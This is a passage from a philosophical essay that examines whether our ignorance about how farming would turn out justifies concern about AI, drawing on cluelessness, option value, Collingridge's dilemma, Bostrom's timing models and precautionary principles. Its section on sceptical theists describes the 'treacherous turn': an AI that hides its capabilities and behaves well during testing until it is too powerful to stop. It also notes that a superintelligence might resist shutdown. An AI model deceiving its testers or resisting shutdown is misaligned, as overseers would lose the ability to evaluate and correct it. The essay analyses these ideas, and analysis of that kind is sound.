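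Hardly anyone has scored forecasts of whether a technology would be good or bad for people. Luu looked briefly at well-known pessimists and found them no more accurate than the optimists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, and when they did not, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". We can at least ask whether AI will be good or bad for people, which foragers could not ask about farming, but we have no track record of answering such questions well.

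The comparison with foragers is strongest for indirect effects. The science-fiction writers got about a third of their predictions about economic and cultural effects right, but such scores count only the effects that somebody thought to predict. If nobody in 1967 thought of an important effect of computers, the omission does not lower Kahn and Wiener's score. Foragers failed to foresee writing or taxation for the same reason, because these possibilities did not occur to them. To measure this kind of failure, someone would have to list the important changes of the past fifty years and check whether anyone had predicted each of them.

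## From not knowing to being concerned

The concern premise is that we ought to worry and prepare when a technology's effects may be vast and we cannot foresee them. One might object that this is an argument from ignorance, the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. People do commit this fallacy when they reason that AI will probably destroy us because nobody has shown that it won't. Nobody has shown that AI won't save us either, so the same reasoning would let them conclude that it probably will.

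But the concern premise is about what to do, and it need not involve any mistake about what is true. A hiker who can't tell whether the ice on a lake will hold her can sensibly stay on the shore without believing it will crack. She may even think it will probably hold. Her decision does depend, though, on knowing that people drown when ice breaks and that crossing would save her only an hour's walk. If she were carrying medicine to someone dying on the far side, she might cross even if she were just as unsure about the ice.

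So the concern premise isn't a fallacy, but it needs some knowledge of what we stand to gain or lose.

### Unknown harms and unknown benefits

The symmetry problem is that unknown effects may be good as well as bad, so ignorance by itself favours neither alarm nor hope. Suppose someone had told a forager that sowing barley would have enormous consequences that she couldn't foresee. Those consequences included epidemics and kings, but also anaesthetics and novels. The warning alone would have given her no more reason to throw her seed away than to sow twice as much.

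Philosophers call a similar problem cluelessness. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman attacks consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. He argues that we can't know most of the consequences of what we do, so they can't guide us. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example of a doctor who saved a pregnant woman's life many centuries ago. This seems clearly good, but the woman turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

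In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects two ways of dismissing the worry. One is that an act's effects fade over time. But if you help an old lady across the road, the two of you delay other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly an effect of your help.

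The mathematics of random walks counts against the other suggestion, that the good and bad effects will roughly cancel out. Someone who steps one metre left or right at the toss of a coin will on average be about eight metres from the start after a hundred steps, and about eighty after ten thousand. Similarly, the more unforeseen effects an act has, the further their sum is likely to be from zero. Greaves concludes that we can hardly ever know which of two acts will in fact turn out better.

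She thinks we can still decide sensibly by comparing the acts' expected value, the average value of their possible outcomes weighted by probability. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her on the kerb does. The two stories should have the same probability, so they don't affect the comparison, and the remaining difference is that helping gets the old lady across the road.

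This reply relies on the principle of indifference, by which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, you could give red a probability of one half by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or one tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because we use one whenever we trust a medical trial. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concludes that nobody can defend the principle independently but that practical reasoning is impossible without it.

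If our ignorance about AI is like our ignorance about the old lady, it gives us no reason for concern. We should then ignore the unknown effects and decide by the ones we can foresee.

However, Greaves also describes a harder kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness. Giving people bed nets prevents children from dying of malaria. It also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments are not mirror images of each other, so we can't just cancel them, and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

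AI seems to be a case of this second kind. There are specific reasons to expect AI to cure diseases and specific reasons to fear that people will lose control of it, and nobody has a standard method for adding them up. This is a better description of our position than total ignorance, but it still doesn't favour caution. Greaves suggests that in such cases we may need a whole set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Suppose that on some of our estimates building AI has the higher expected value, and on others not building it does. She considers three rules for what to do then:

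- A liberal rule permits an act unless every estimate favours some alternative. Both building and not building are then permissible.
- A restrictive rule forbids an act if any estimate favours an alternative. Both are then wrong.
- Her preferred rule makes it indeterminate whether either is permissible.

None of these rules treats building differently from not building. She also notes that people face the same kind of problem when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most choose without great anguish. A critical note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. If so, we have even less guidance than she thinks, but still no reason to lean towards alarm.

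### Irreversible loss and the urn of inventions

An advocate of the argument needs some difference between the good and bad possibilities to get from ignorance to concern. The most promising difference is that some losses are permanent. Humanity can still have a useful technology after postponing it by ten years, but an extinct species can't try again.

This is a strong reason for care wherever extinction is a real possibility. But postponing a benefit is also irreversible for anyone who dies waiting for it, and a new technology might prevent a permanent loss, for instance by stopping a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. An advocate therefore has to claim that building the technology is more likely to cause a permanent disaster than to avert one, and she can't infer that from ignorance.

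*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is Bostrom's best-known attempt to show that invention itself is dangerous. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white and grey balls but no black one so far. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since nobody checks a ball's colour before drawing it. We also can't put a ball back, because we are not good at un-inventing things.

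Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the nuclear bomb. Real nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. But suppose that when Szilard worked out the idea of a chain reaction, it had turned out that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a source of electricity. Cities might not have survived this for long. Before physicists had done the relevant work, nobody could have known that a nuclear explosion would be harder to set off than that.

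The urn breaks the symmetry because a single black ball is enough to destroy civilization, however many white balls came before it. If one ball in a hundred were black, the chance of drawing a hundred without hitting one would be about 37 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows whether the urn contains any black balls. The record so far suggests that they are not very common, but it may make the risk look smaller than it is, since a civilization that had drawn one would probably not have survived to examine its record.

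White balls may matter more than this suggests, because some could protect us from a black one. Bostrom discusses much more effective policing and stronger global governance as remedies, with reservations, and does not conclude that people should stop inventing things. As an argument about AI, the urn is incomplete, because it gives us a reason to examine each new technology carefully but doesn't show whether AI is a black ball.

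### What waiting is worth

If a choice is irreversible and we expect to know more later, we can gain by putting it off. Economists call this gain option value. A simple example with made-up numbers shows what it depends on.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and nobody can undo it once it exists. Building it now is worth 0 on average. Waiting loses 5, because people go without the technology in the meantime. If we learn for certain while waiting whether the technology is good, we build it only if it is. The chance of that is one half, so waiting is worth 50 − 5 = 45 on average. If we learn nothing, we face the same choice as before, so waiting is worth −5.

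Waiting would usually bring some information but not certainty. Suppose it produces a signal that is right with probability q, whether the technology is good or bad, and we build only if the signal is favourable, which happens half the time. Building is then worth 100q − 100(1 − q), or 100(2q − 1). So waiting is worth 50(2q − 1) − 5, which is positive only if q is greater than 0.55.

| Accuracy of the signal | Value of waiting |
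|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | −5 |
| 55% | 0 |
| 70% | 15 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 100% | 45 |

A signal that is right only slightly more than half the time is enough to justify waiting here, but only because waiting reduces the payoff so little. If waiting reduced the payoff by 20, the signal would have to be right more than 70 per cent of the time, and if it reduced the payoff by more than 50, even perfect information would not justify waiting.

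Irreversibility is just as important. Suppose we could dismantle a bad technology after it had done only 10 units of damage. Building it now would then be worth 45, the same as waiting for perfect information, because we would learn from the technology itself.

Someone worried about AI might say that the bad outcome is far worse than the good outcome is good. If we change the −100 to −1,000, building now is worth −450 and we should certainly not do it. This case for precaution doesn't require better foresight. But it assumes that the possible loss is ten times the possible gain. We would need to know a lot about the technology to say that, and opponents of any other invention could make the same claim. The larger loss also makes it harder to justify building later. For waiting to be better than giving up the technology altogether, which is worth 0, the signal would have to be right about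 92 per cent of the time.

So if the stakes are equal, a delay is worthwhile only if our foresight improves during it, and the historical premise gives us a reason to doubt that it will. If the foragers had put off farming for another five hundred years, they would have learned more about barley but nothing about the kings that farming would lead to. The harder it was for them to overcome their ignorance, and the more closely we resemble them, the less we would gain by waiting.

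An advocate can avoid this problem by saying that we are better placed than the foragers because we can study AI while we delay. This is quite plausible, but it gives up part of the similarity premise, so the comparison with foragers then provides less of the support for delay.

She might also say that she is asking people to prepare, not to wait. Some preparations, such as storing food or having more than one source of electricity, are useful in many futures. They require less foresight than deciding whether to build, but they do require some. A family can insure its house without predicting a fire, but it must know that houses burn down and that money would help afterwards. If people knew only that a change would be large, they could do very little to prepare for it.

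### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting also has a practical problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the economy and everyday life depend on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions a British royal commission of the early twentieth century that thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. That was easy to fix by tarring the roads, but by the time people worried about what cars did to cities and the air, millions of them depended on driving. Farming fits this pattern too, since people could go back to gathering only while they were few, and at that stage they didn't know they might want to.

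The dilemma counts against waiting to see what a technology does, since we may learn its effects too late to act on them. It counts equally against trying to settle everything in advance. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that are easy to correct when they turn out badly, and keeping alternatives available. In the worked example, this means choosing the technology that we could dismantle after 10 units of damage.

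His advice requires less foresight than a forecast, because we may be able to tell that a decision will be hard to reverse without knowing whether we will regret it. This is probably the most useful form of the concern premise. But it gives us reason to worry about technologies because they are hard to reverse, not because they are unpredictable. To apply it to AI, we would need reason to think that AI will be hard to correct. A superintelligence with its own goals might well be, since it could resist being switched off.

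### Sceptical theists and AI doomsayers

People could avoid Collingridge's dilemma if testing an AI before release showed them what it is like. Bostrom has given a reason to doubt such tests. The legal scholar John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares Bostrom's reasoning with a well-known argument in the philosophy of religion.

Many philosophers have argued that terrible suffering is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. In one standard example, a deer dies slowly in a forest fire with nobody to see it. The deer's suffering seems to serve no purpose, so they argue that it probably serves none, and that a good God would have prevented it. Sceptical theists reply that our minds are too limited for this inference, because the suffering may be necessary for a greater good that we can't conceive of.

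Bostrom argues that developers may infer that an AI is safe because it behaves well in a closed test environment, but an AI with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well until it was too powerful to stop. It might also hide its capabilities. Bostrom calls the moment when such a system stops pretending the treacherous turn. On Danaher's reading, both Bostrom and the sceptical theists appeal to the limits of human knowledge to block an inference from how things seem to how they are.

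If a sceptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death, it seems obvious that she should help. But on her own view the child's suffering may be necessary for a greater good, so critics say that she ought to be unable to decide what to do. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may lead to a similar problem. If an AI could hide its abilities, then for all we know a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson was already doing so. Either this is absurd and Bostrom should revise his view, or it is right and we should be far more worried than he is, and perhaps stop all AI research. Danaher does not choose between the two.

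He uses the comparison against the treacherous turn, but it also applies to the historical-ignorance argument. Someone who says that AI's effects are beyond our understanding would have to allow that what looks like a coming disaster might be for the best, just as the sceptical theist does with the deer.

The best reply is to doubt only what we have a specific reason to doubt. We have such a reason when an AI has goals and can tell when people are testing it, because it might behave well only to pass the test. An engineer who loads a bridge with lorries doesn't have this worry. A dangerous AI would have a strong motive to look safe, while a safe one would have little motive to look dangerous, so passing a test is weaker evidence than it seems, but failing one is still strong evidence. We needn't suspect Watson to the same degree, because we had independent reasons to think that it couldn't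 plan to deceive its testers.

Danaher himself notes one difference that supports this reply. If God created everything, everything we experience is some evidence of his intentions. Our evidence about an AI might come mainly from an artificial test environment, so it would be reasonable to trust that evidence less.

The reply answers at least the charge that the treacherous turn leads to general scepticism. It does little to support the argument from farming, because it relies on something we know about agents with goals, and wild barley has no goals to conceal.

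### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom does not seem to think that uncertainty is enough to justify delay, since his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) does not recommend a long one. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether, and when, to have a dangerous operation. Waiting is dangerous too, since about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks this comparison is better than the one critics of AI often make, which is that building it is like playing Russian roulette.

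The paper depends on two large restrictions. It considers only the interests of people alive now, and it sets aside what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, ageing ends and they have about 1,400 years left on average, because their risk of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would fall to 33 per cent if superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years.

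Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe at the start, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of dying before and after a successful launch (1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. Roughly, it is worth waiting as long as another year removes more risk of catastrophe than it adds risk of dying first. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

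| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk left at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The first row is the most surprising. If safety research makes almost no progress, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, despite an even chance of killing everyone, because people would die of old age before the risk fell by much. If the starting risk is extremely high and safety work achieves next to nothing, the best choice is never to launch. As in the signal example, the value of waiting depends on how much it achieves.

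Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die at once, so Bostrom also considers a version in which extra years matter less the more of them a person already has. This makes longer waits worthwhile. Caring less about the distant future has the same effect, but it can favour an earlier launch if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

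Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could then study it directly. He supposes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many versions of the model it is best to reach this stage quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is an attempt to find an exception to Collingridge's dilemma, a period when people already know a good deal about the technology and can still hold it back. Bostrom observes that the leading developer could use up its lead on safety work, but that any such lead is currently only a few months, so this period might be short.

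In the most elaborate version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it first exists. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers run a test each time they cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to the remaining risk. The best launch date then depends on the results instead of being fixed in advance. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. So Bostrom does think tests can justify a launch, which counts against reading him as a complete sceptic about them. But his model makes this easy by assuming that a very dangerous system usually fails, when one capable of a treacherous turn might pass every time.

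Bostrom applies the principle of indifference when he treats seven values as equally likely, and the result depends on which values he chooses, as it did with the colours of the books. His seven happen to average 50 per cent. Someone who gave equal weight to 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 99 per cent would start from an average of about 27 per cent. A person who took the historical-ignorance argument seriously might say that we aren't entitled to either figure, but then she couldn't calculate how long to wait.

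Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help more, move the work to less scrupulous countries, or become a permanent ban. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that he had also planned to analyse timing in terms of existential risk, but left this out because of length.

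That omission could change the answer completely. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that when we count everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's 2026 paper as a case for accelerating AI development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Faster development isn't always best in Bostrom's models, and someone who cares about future generations can reject the models' main assumption while being just as uncertain as Bostrom about what AI will do.

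## The objection that the argument covers every speculative technology

In the six-step version of the historical-ignorance argument, AI appears only in the last two steps. The historical premise is about hunter-gatherers, the similarity premise is about people today, and the concern premise is about any technology with vast and unforeseeable effects. A critic can therefore replace AI with another technology and see whether the reasoning still works. With teleportation, the argument becomes that hunter-gatherers could not have anticipated farming, we are no better placed to anticipate what teleportation would do, its effects may be vast, and so we ought to be concerned about it.

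Hardly anyone thinks we should worry about teleportation. If the argument supports worrying about it as well as it supports worrying about AI, the argument proves too much: its reasoning, if sound, would also establish conclusions that hardly anyone accepts. The same objection applies with other speculative technologies, which people have described but not built, such as antigravity, time travel and the levitation on Clarke's list of expected inventions.

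### What the substitution shows

The objection needs careful wording because almost any argument allows substitutions of this kind. For example, all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal. Replacing Socrates with a marble statue produces the false premise that the statue is a man, but this does not weaken the argument about Socrates. Similarly, an advocate of the historical-ignorance argument can accept the premise about AI and reject the matching premise about teleportation, perhaps because nobody knows how to move a person instantly from one place to another.

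But she can't get this difference from the history. If her only reason for the AI premise is that foragers failed to foresee farming, she has the same reason to accept the premise about teleportation. The objection therefore refutes an argument that relies on the historical, similarity and concern premises alone, but not one that adds evidence about AI.

People have already made such substitutions in earnest. Bostrom himself drew his 2006 lesson from farming for nanotechnology, and it would read the same with AI in its place. But *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* recommends looking at earlier revolutions "if we believe" that nanotechnology will eventually amount to one. The belief comes from some other source, and the history then helps people who hold it think about what to do. An advocate of the historical-ignorance argument who uses the history to support the belief itself goes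 further than Bostrom did.

People have also cited farming as a precedent for redesigning the human body. In *If and Then*, a critique of ethical debates about imagined technologies, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) quotes the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who lists agriculture, plumbing and clothes as earlier attempts "to transcend our nature". Nordmann replies that farming made the world easier to manage for people whose bodies and minds remained as limited as before, whereas the new technologies are supposed to remove those limits. He is right that the two aims differ, although a technology can have enormous effects whatever its aim. The exchange mainly shows that farming is little help in predicting which technology comes next, since Caplan used it to reassure people about one technology and others use it to alarm them about another.

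### The "if" and the "then"

Nordmann mainly criticises "if-then" sentences in which the "if" is a technology that is merely possible and the "then" is a consequence that seems to need attention now. The reader has half forgotten the "if" by the end of the sentence. For example, if molecular manufacturing (machines that build things atom by atom) is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise the economy. If machines come to act more and more on their own, we need to change the criminal law to hold them responsible. If researchers could abolish ageing, then anyone who objects to their research is letting people die.

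Readers can make the same mistake with the historical-ignorance argument. Its premise is only that the effects of AI *may* be vast, but a reader who has just heard about cities and epidemics can easily forget the "may" by the conclusion.

Nordmann accuses Bostrom of a related mistake about AI. In a 2006 chapter, Bostrom wrote that it was at least as unwarranted to assume that AI is impossible or thousands of years away as to assume the opposite. He argued that anyone who imagined 2050 without human-level AI was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so it was important to consider that such machines might exist by then. Nordmann reads Bostrom as inferring from uncertainty that the two outcomes are equally probable. He compares this with the demand that schools teach creationism because biologists can't offer absolute proof of evolution.

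This is somewhat unfair, because Bostrom did not say that the probabilities were equal. But Nordmann also restates the reasoning as the rule that if we can't be sure something is impossible, we should take it seriously. He is right to reject that rule, because it would require us to take teleportation seriously. Bostrom's sentence becomes absurd if we substitute teleportation for AI, since assuming that people in 2050 will still travel by train isn't a big assumption. The original sounds reasonable only because we think there is some evidence that AI is feasible, and Bostrom needed that evidence to say the assumption "could well" be false.

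Nordmann gives climate change as an example of how to do better. Before governments discussed what to do about global warming, they satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least very plausible. They did not need to assume any scientific breakthrough. He adds that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

Nordmann's own doubts about breakthroughs have a mixed record. He criticises a forecast in the minutes of a workshop on devices that connect brains to computers. Paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits a minute four years later, and the forecast was that at a similar rate of progress they might communicate at about the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that no existing trend led from such devices to the communication of thought. But the forecast was only a few years early. In 2023 two American teams reported implants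 that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, the faster being about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Nordmann was right that this isn't mind-reading, because the implants pick up the brain's signals for moving the mouth and throat.

His other examples have also turned out differently from each other. Lawyers now argue about who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, though few propose punishing the system itself, while nobody has built a molecular factory. In 2007 both looked like speculation, and nobody could have learned from studying the first farmers which to take more seriously.

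### Whether speculation wastes attention

Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is a scarce resource. When ethicists discuss machines that read thoughts, they neglect existing technologies such as deep-brain stimulation, in which switching on an implanted electrode can relieve tremors or severe depression. Doctors were already using it to change patients' moods while philosophers debated immortality. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, an essay in The New Atlantis, makes a similar complaint. Bioethics began in the 1960s, thousands of years after medicine, whereas the founders of nanoethics were setting up their discipline largely before it had a subject.

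In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that whether an issue is speculative is irrelevant. Ethicists should work on whatever matters most, and they can't identify it without considering things that may never happen. If they ignored every remote possibility, scientists would have no ethical guidance until it was too late to change course. She also pointed out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is as bad on average as the certainty of a thousand.

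This is a strong reply to anyone who wants ethicists to discuss only the present. Attention is limited, as Nordmann says, but that is a reason to compare problems, and we can't compare them without thinking about them. Even Nordmann's preference for deep-brain stimulation as a topic depends on a judgement that machines won't read thoughts soon.

Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, say that the claim that raising an irrelevant worry does less harm than being unprepared overlooks the value of what people could have done instead. Six years after three Toronto bioethicists complained that hardly anyone was studying the ethics of nanotechnology, the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. Much of this work was about distant prospects. Meanwhile, few ethicists were studying the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely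 to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals. Nordmann and Rip add that ethicists who discuss a technology make it look more credible, which is one reason its most visionary promoters are the first to ask for an ethical debate.

Roache could accept all of this, since anyone setting priorities has to weigh opportunity costs. Nordmann and Rip acknowledge that speculation is part of how ethics works, and ask for plausibility checks on promises about new technologies. The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a middle position. He holds that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology as long as people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and don't present it as applied ethics.

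The remaining dispute is mostly about how well ethicists do these checks. For AI, Roache's method is more demanding than it first appears. To rank AI above other problems, we need some idea of how likely it is to do great harm and how much we could do about it. The foragers' failure to foresee farming gives us neither, and any lesson we can draw from it applies to every technology on the list.

### Precautions that might cause the catastrophe

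The concern premise resembles the precautionary principle, which many laws and treaties contain in some form. The principle is roughly that we should guard against a serious harm before we have proof that it will happen. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson showed that its many versions share a structure. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that each version specifies a kind of damage, how much we must know about whether an activity would cause it, and a remedy, such as a ban or further research.

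The concern premise fits this pattern. The damage is a vast effect, the knowledge required is almost none, and the remedy is to worry and prepare. The premise requires even less than the versions Manson had in mind, because under those we must say what the harmful effect would be.

Manson mainly criticizes what he calls the catastrophe principle, by which we should take precautions whenever an activity might, for all we know, be catastrophic. He objects that the precautions might also be catastrophic, for all we know, so the principle has contradictory implications for technologies such as AI and teleportation. It implies that we should ban teleportation research, because the research might somehow destroy the world, but also that we should not, because a ban might leave us without the one means of escaping some future disaster.

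The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes a similar criticism of any version of the precautionary principle that requires regulation without evidence that harm is likely. He thinks we should reject such a principle "because it leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all.

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who gave an early version of the precautionary principle, thought we should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss. That would break the tie between them, but as Turner and Hartzell point out, he did not say how much more weight. His rule also doesn't help us choose between two prophecies of doom, one about AI and one about doing without it.

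A more promising repair is to require some evidence that an activity is dangerous before the principle applies. Turner and Hartzell call the difficulty with this the threshold problem. If we require very little evidence, every activity counts as a threat, but if we require a lot, the principle no longer covers the uncertain cases it was meant for. They regard this as a serious weakness, but someone worried about AI could accept it and set a threshold that AI meets and teleportation doesn't. She would then have to provide evidence that AI is dangerous instead of relying on our ignorance.

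The strength of Manson's criticism also depends on the remedy. It is strongest against a ban, because giving up a technology means giving up whatever good it would have done. It is weaker against thinking about a technology or funding a few researchers to study it, because these steps are unlikely to end the world. A cautious reading of the concern premise therefore survives, but it supports only modest measures.

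### Many gods and a mugger

Manson's criticism has the same form as a well-known reply to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician. Pascal argued that we should believe in God even if we doubt that he exists. If God exists, believers gain eternal happiness and unbelievers lose it, and if he doesn't, believers lose little. The reply is that there are many possible gods. One of them might reward people who believe only what the evidence supports and punish those who believe just to be safe. Pascal's reasoning would then give us just as much reason not to believe.

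The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager applies the substitution test to religion. *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, an article in Philosophy Now that goes on to apply the wager's structure to AI, describes the objection as extremely effective but acknowledges that Pascal still has able defenders. A defender can reply that some gods are more probable than others. That is the right kind of answer, but it requires looking for evidence about particular gods, which Pascal had hoped to avoid.

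The problem arises even when the rewards are finite. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells of a mugger without a weapon who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him. But Pascal always chooses the act with the highest expected value, and he thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, so the mugger can raise the offer until Pascal accepts. If Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger is honest is one in a billion, a promise worth two billion wallets is enough. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky invented the story, and in his version the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

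The philosopher Dylan Balfour presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, and appeals to the enormous number of people who may live in the future. Any everyday act has some minute chance of affecting whether they exist, so the pint could be worth more than it costs. This version is harder to dismiss because the claims about the future are plausible and the stranger doesn't claim to have magical powers.

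Several critics think worry about AI is a mugging of this kind. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes people who say we should surely devote some brainpower to preventing superintelligent machines from wiping us out, even if the chance of that is very low. He replies that other risks are more probable and more pressing, and notes that some of the people most worried about AI were the first to identify the fallacy.

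The sociologist Steve Fuller goes further in an essay for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of emerging technologies. He says that the idea of existential risk works like Pascal's wager, since the size of the catastrophe makes up psychologically for how unlikely it is. He thinks it has turned the precautionary principle from a rule about health and the environment into a general view of the world. He also thinks that humans lack the power to build something that would kill everyone, and that we are strong enough to recover from our mistakes. In another piece for IEET, he argues that a disaster that kills many people is much more likely than one that kills everybody.

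Fuller's charge doesn't fit existential risk in general. Bostrom defines existential risk by how bad the outcome would be, whatever its probability. Many people who worry about AI put the chance of disaster at several per cent or more, and a surgeon's warning about a risk of that size wouldn't count as a mugging. Fuller is also confident that we couldn't build anything capable of killing everyone, but this is a prediction about technology that nobody has invented yet, and the foragers' example gives us some reason to distrust such predictions.

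Acting on a small probability can be reasonable. The EA Forum's entry compares the causes that critics call Pascal's muggings with voting, where one person's chance of changing the result may be tiny, yet nobody accuses voters of being duped. But we have a fair idea of how elections work and can estimate that chance from past results, whereas the mugger makes up his offer on the spot.

Another reply is based on the many-gods objection. For every mugger who promises a fortune for the wallet, some unseen person might offer an equal fortune for keeping it, and the mugger seems special only because he is the one talking. This is a good reason to ignore him, but it is also a reason not to single out AI just because people are talking about it. If all we know is that some technology or other may have vast effects, many less famous technologies have as strong a claim on our resources as AI does.

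Fuller's criticism is therefore fair against someone whose only evidence is the history of farming. Such a person can't say whether the probability of disaster is 10 per cent or one in a billion, so they have to rely on how terrible the disaster would be.

### Accepting the result

An advocate could also accept that the argument covers every speculative technology, deny that this is absurd, and say that we should be a little concerned about all of them. Some preparations would help whichever technology arrives, so we wouldn't need a separate institute to study teleportation. Fuller recommends something like this, an idea he takes from Herman Kahn, whose forecasts for the year 2000 had a mixed record. During the Cold War, Kahn asked how people would rebuild after a nuclear war that killed between a quarter and a half of the world's population. Fuller claims that much of what the United States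 developed in this spirit, such as the network that became the Internet, made life better even though the war never came.

Fuller also borrows a distinction from archaeology between reliable tools, which are strong enough to withstand every stress their maker can foresee, and maintainable tools, which are easy to repair after a stress that nobody foresaw. If we can't anticipate the next technological revolution, we should want a maintainable society. He thinks the most likely surprises come from developments that are harmless separately but harmful in combination.

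This seems a sensible policy, and it takes the historical premise more seriously than a campaign about one named technology does. But it doesn't single out AI, and it relies on people being able to repair the damage after an accident, so it offers little protection against an accident that leaves nobody to recover. General preparation may also miss what a particular technology requires. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared work on the safety of superintelligence with trying to design airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They reply that "hard to predict" doesn't mean "impossible to prepare for", and that AI systems already exist to be studied. The existence of these systems is a good reason to treat AI differently from teleportation, but that reason doesn't come from history.

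Some people would accept a conclusion that doesn't single AI out. The computer scientist Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concludes that the risk of AI is essentially like that of any powerful technology. However, this comparison covers only technologies we have reason to think are powerful, and we have no such reason for most speculative ones.

The other way to accept the result is to draw only the argument's weakest conclusion, that being unable to imagine a technology is no reason to dismiss it. That conclusion applies to teleportation as much as to AI, and it is not absurd. We should dismiss teleportation because of what we know about physics and engineering, not because it sounds strange.

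International law contains a precautionary principle of this modest sort. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Turner and Hartzell note that someone could do nothing and still comply, as long as she did not give scientific uncertainty as her excuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* calls principles of this type argumentative, because they concern which arguments people may use rather than what they should do. In this form, the historical-ignorance argument withstands the substitution test, but it no longer shows that anyone should be concerned about AI.

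### Dividing the probability among thirty candidates

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the history can contribute. Suppose we conclude from past revolutions that there is a 90 per cent chance of another within some period, and that a single technology will set it off. We list 30 candidates, including AI and teleportation. Since people have often failed to think of the technology that turned out to matter, we give the list only 40 per cent of this chance and leave the rest to technologies that nobody has named. The list then gets 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 per cent, which is 1.2 per cent for each candidate if we divide it evenly.

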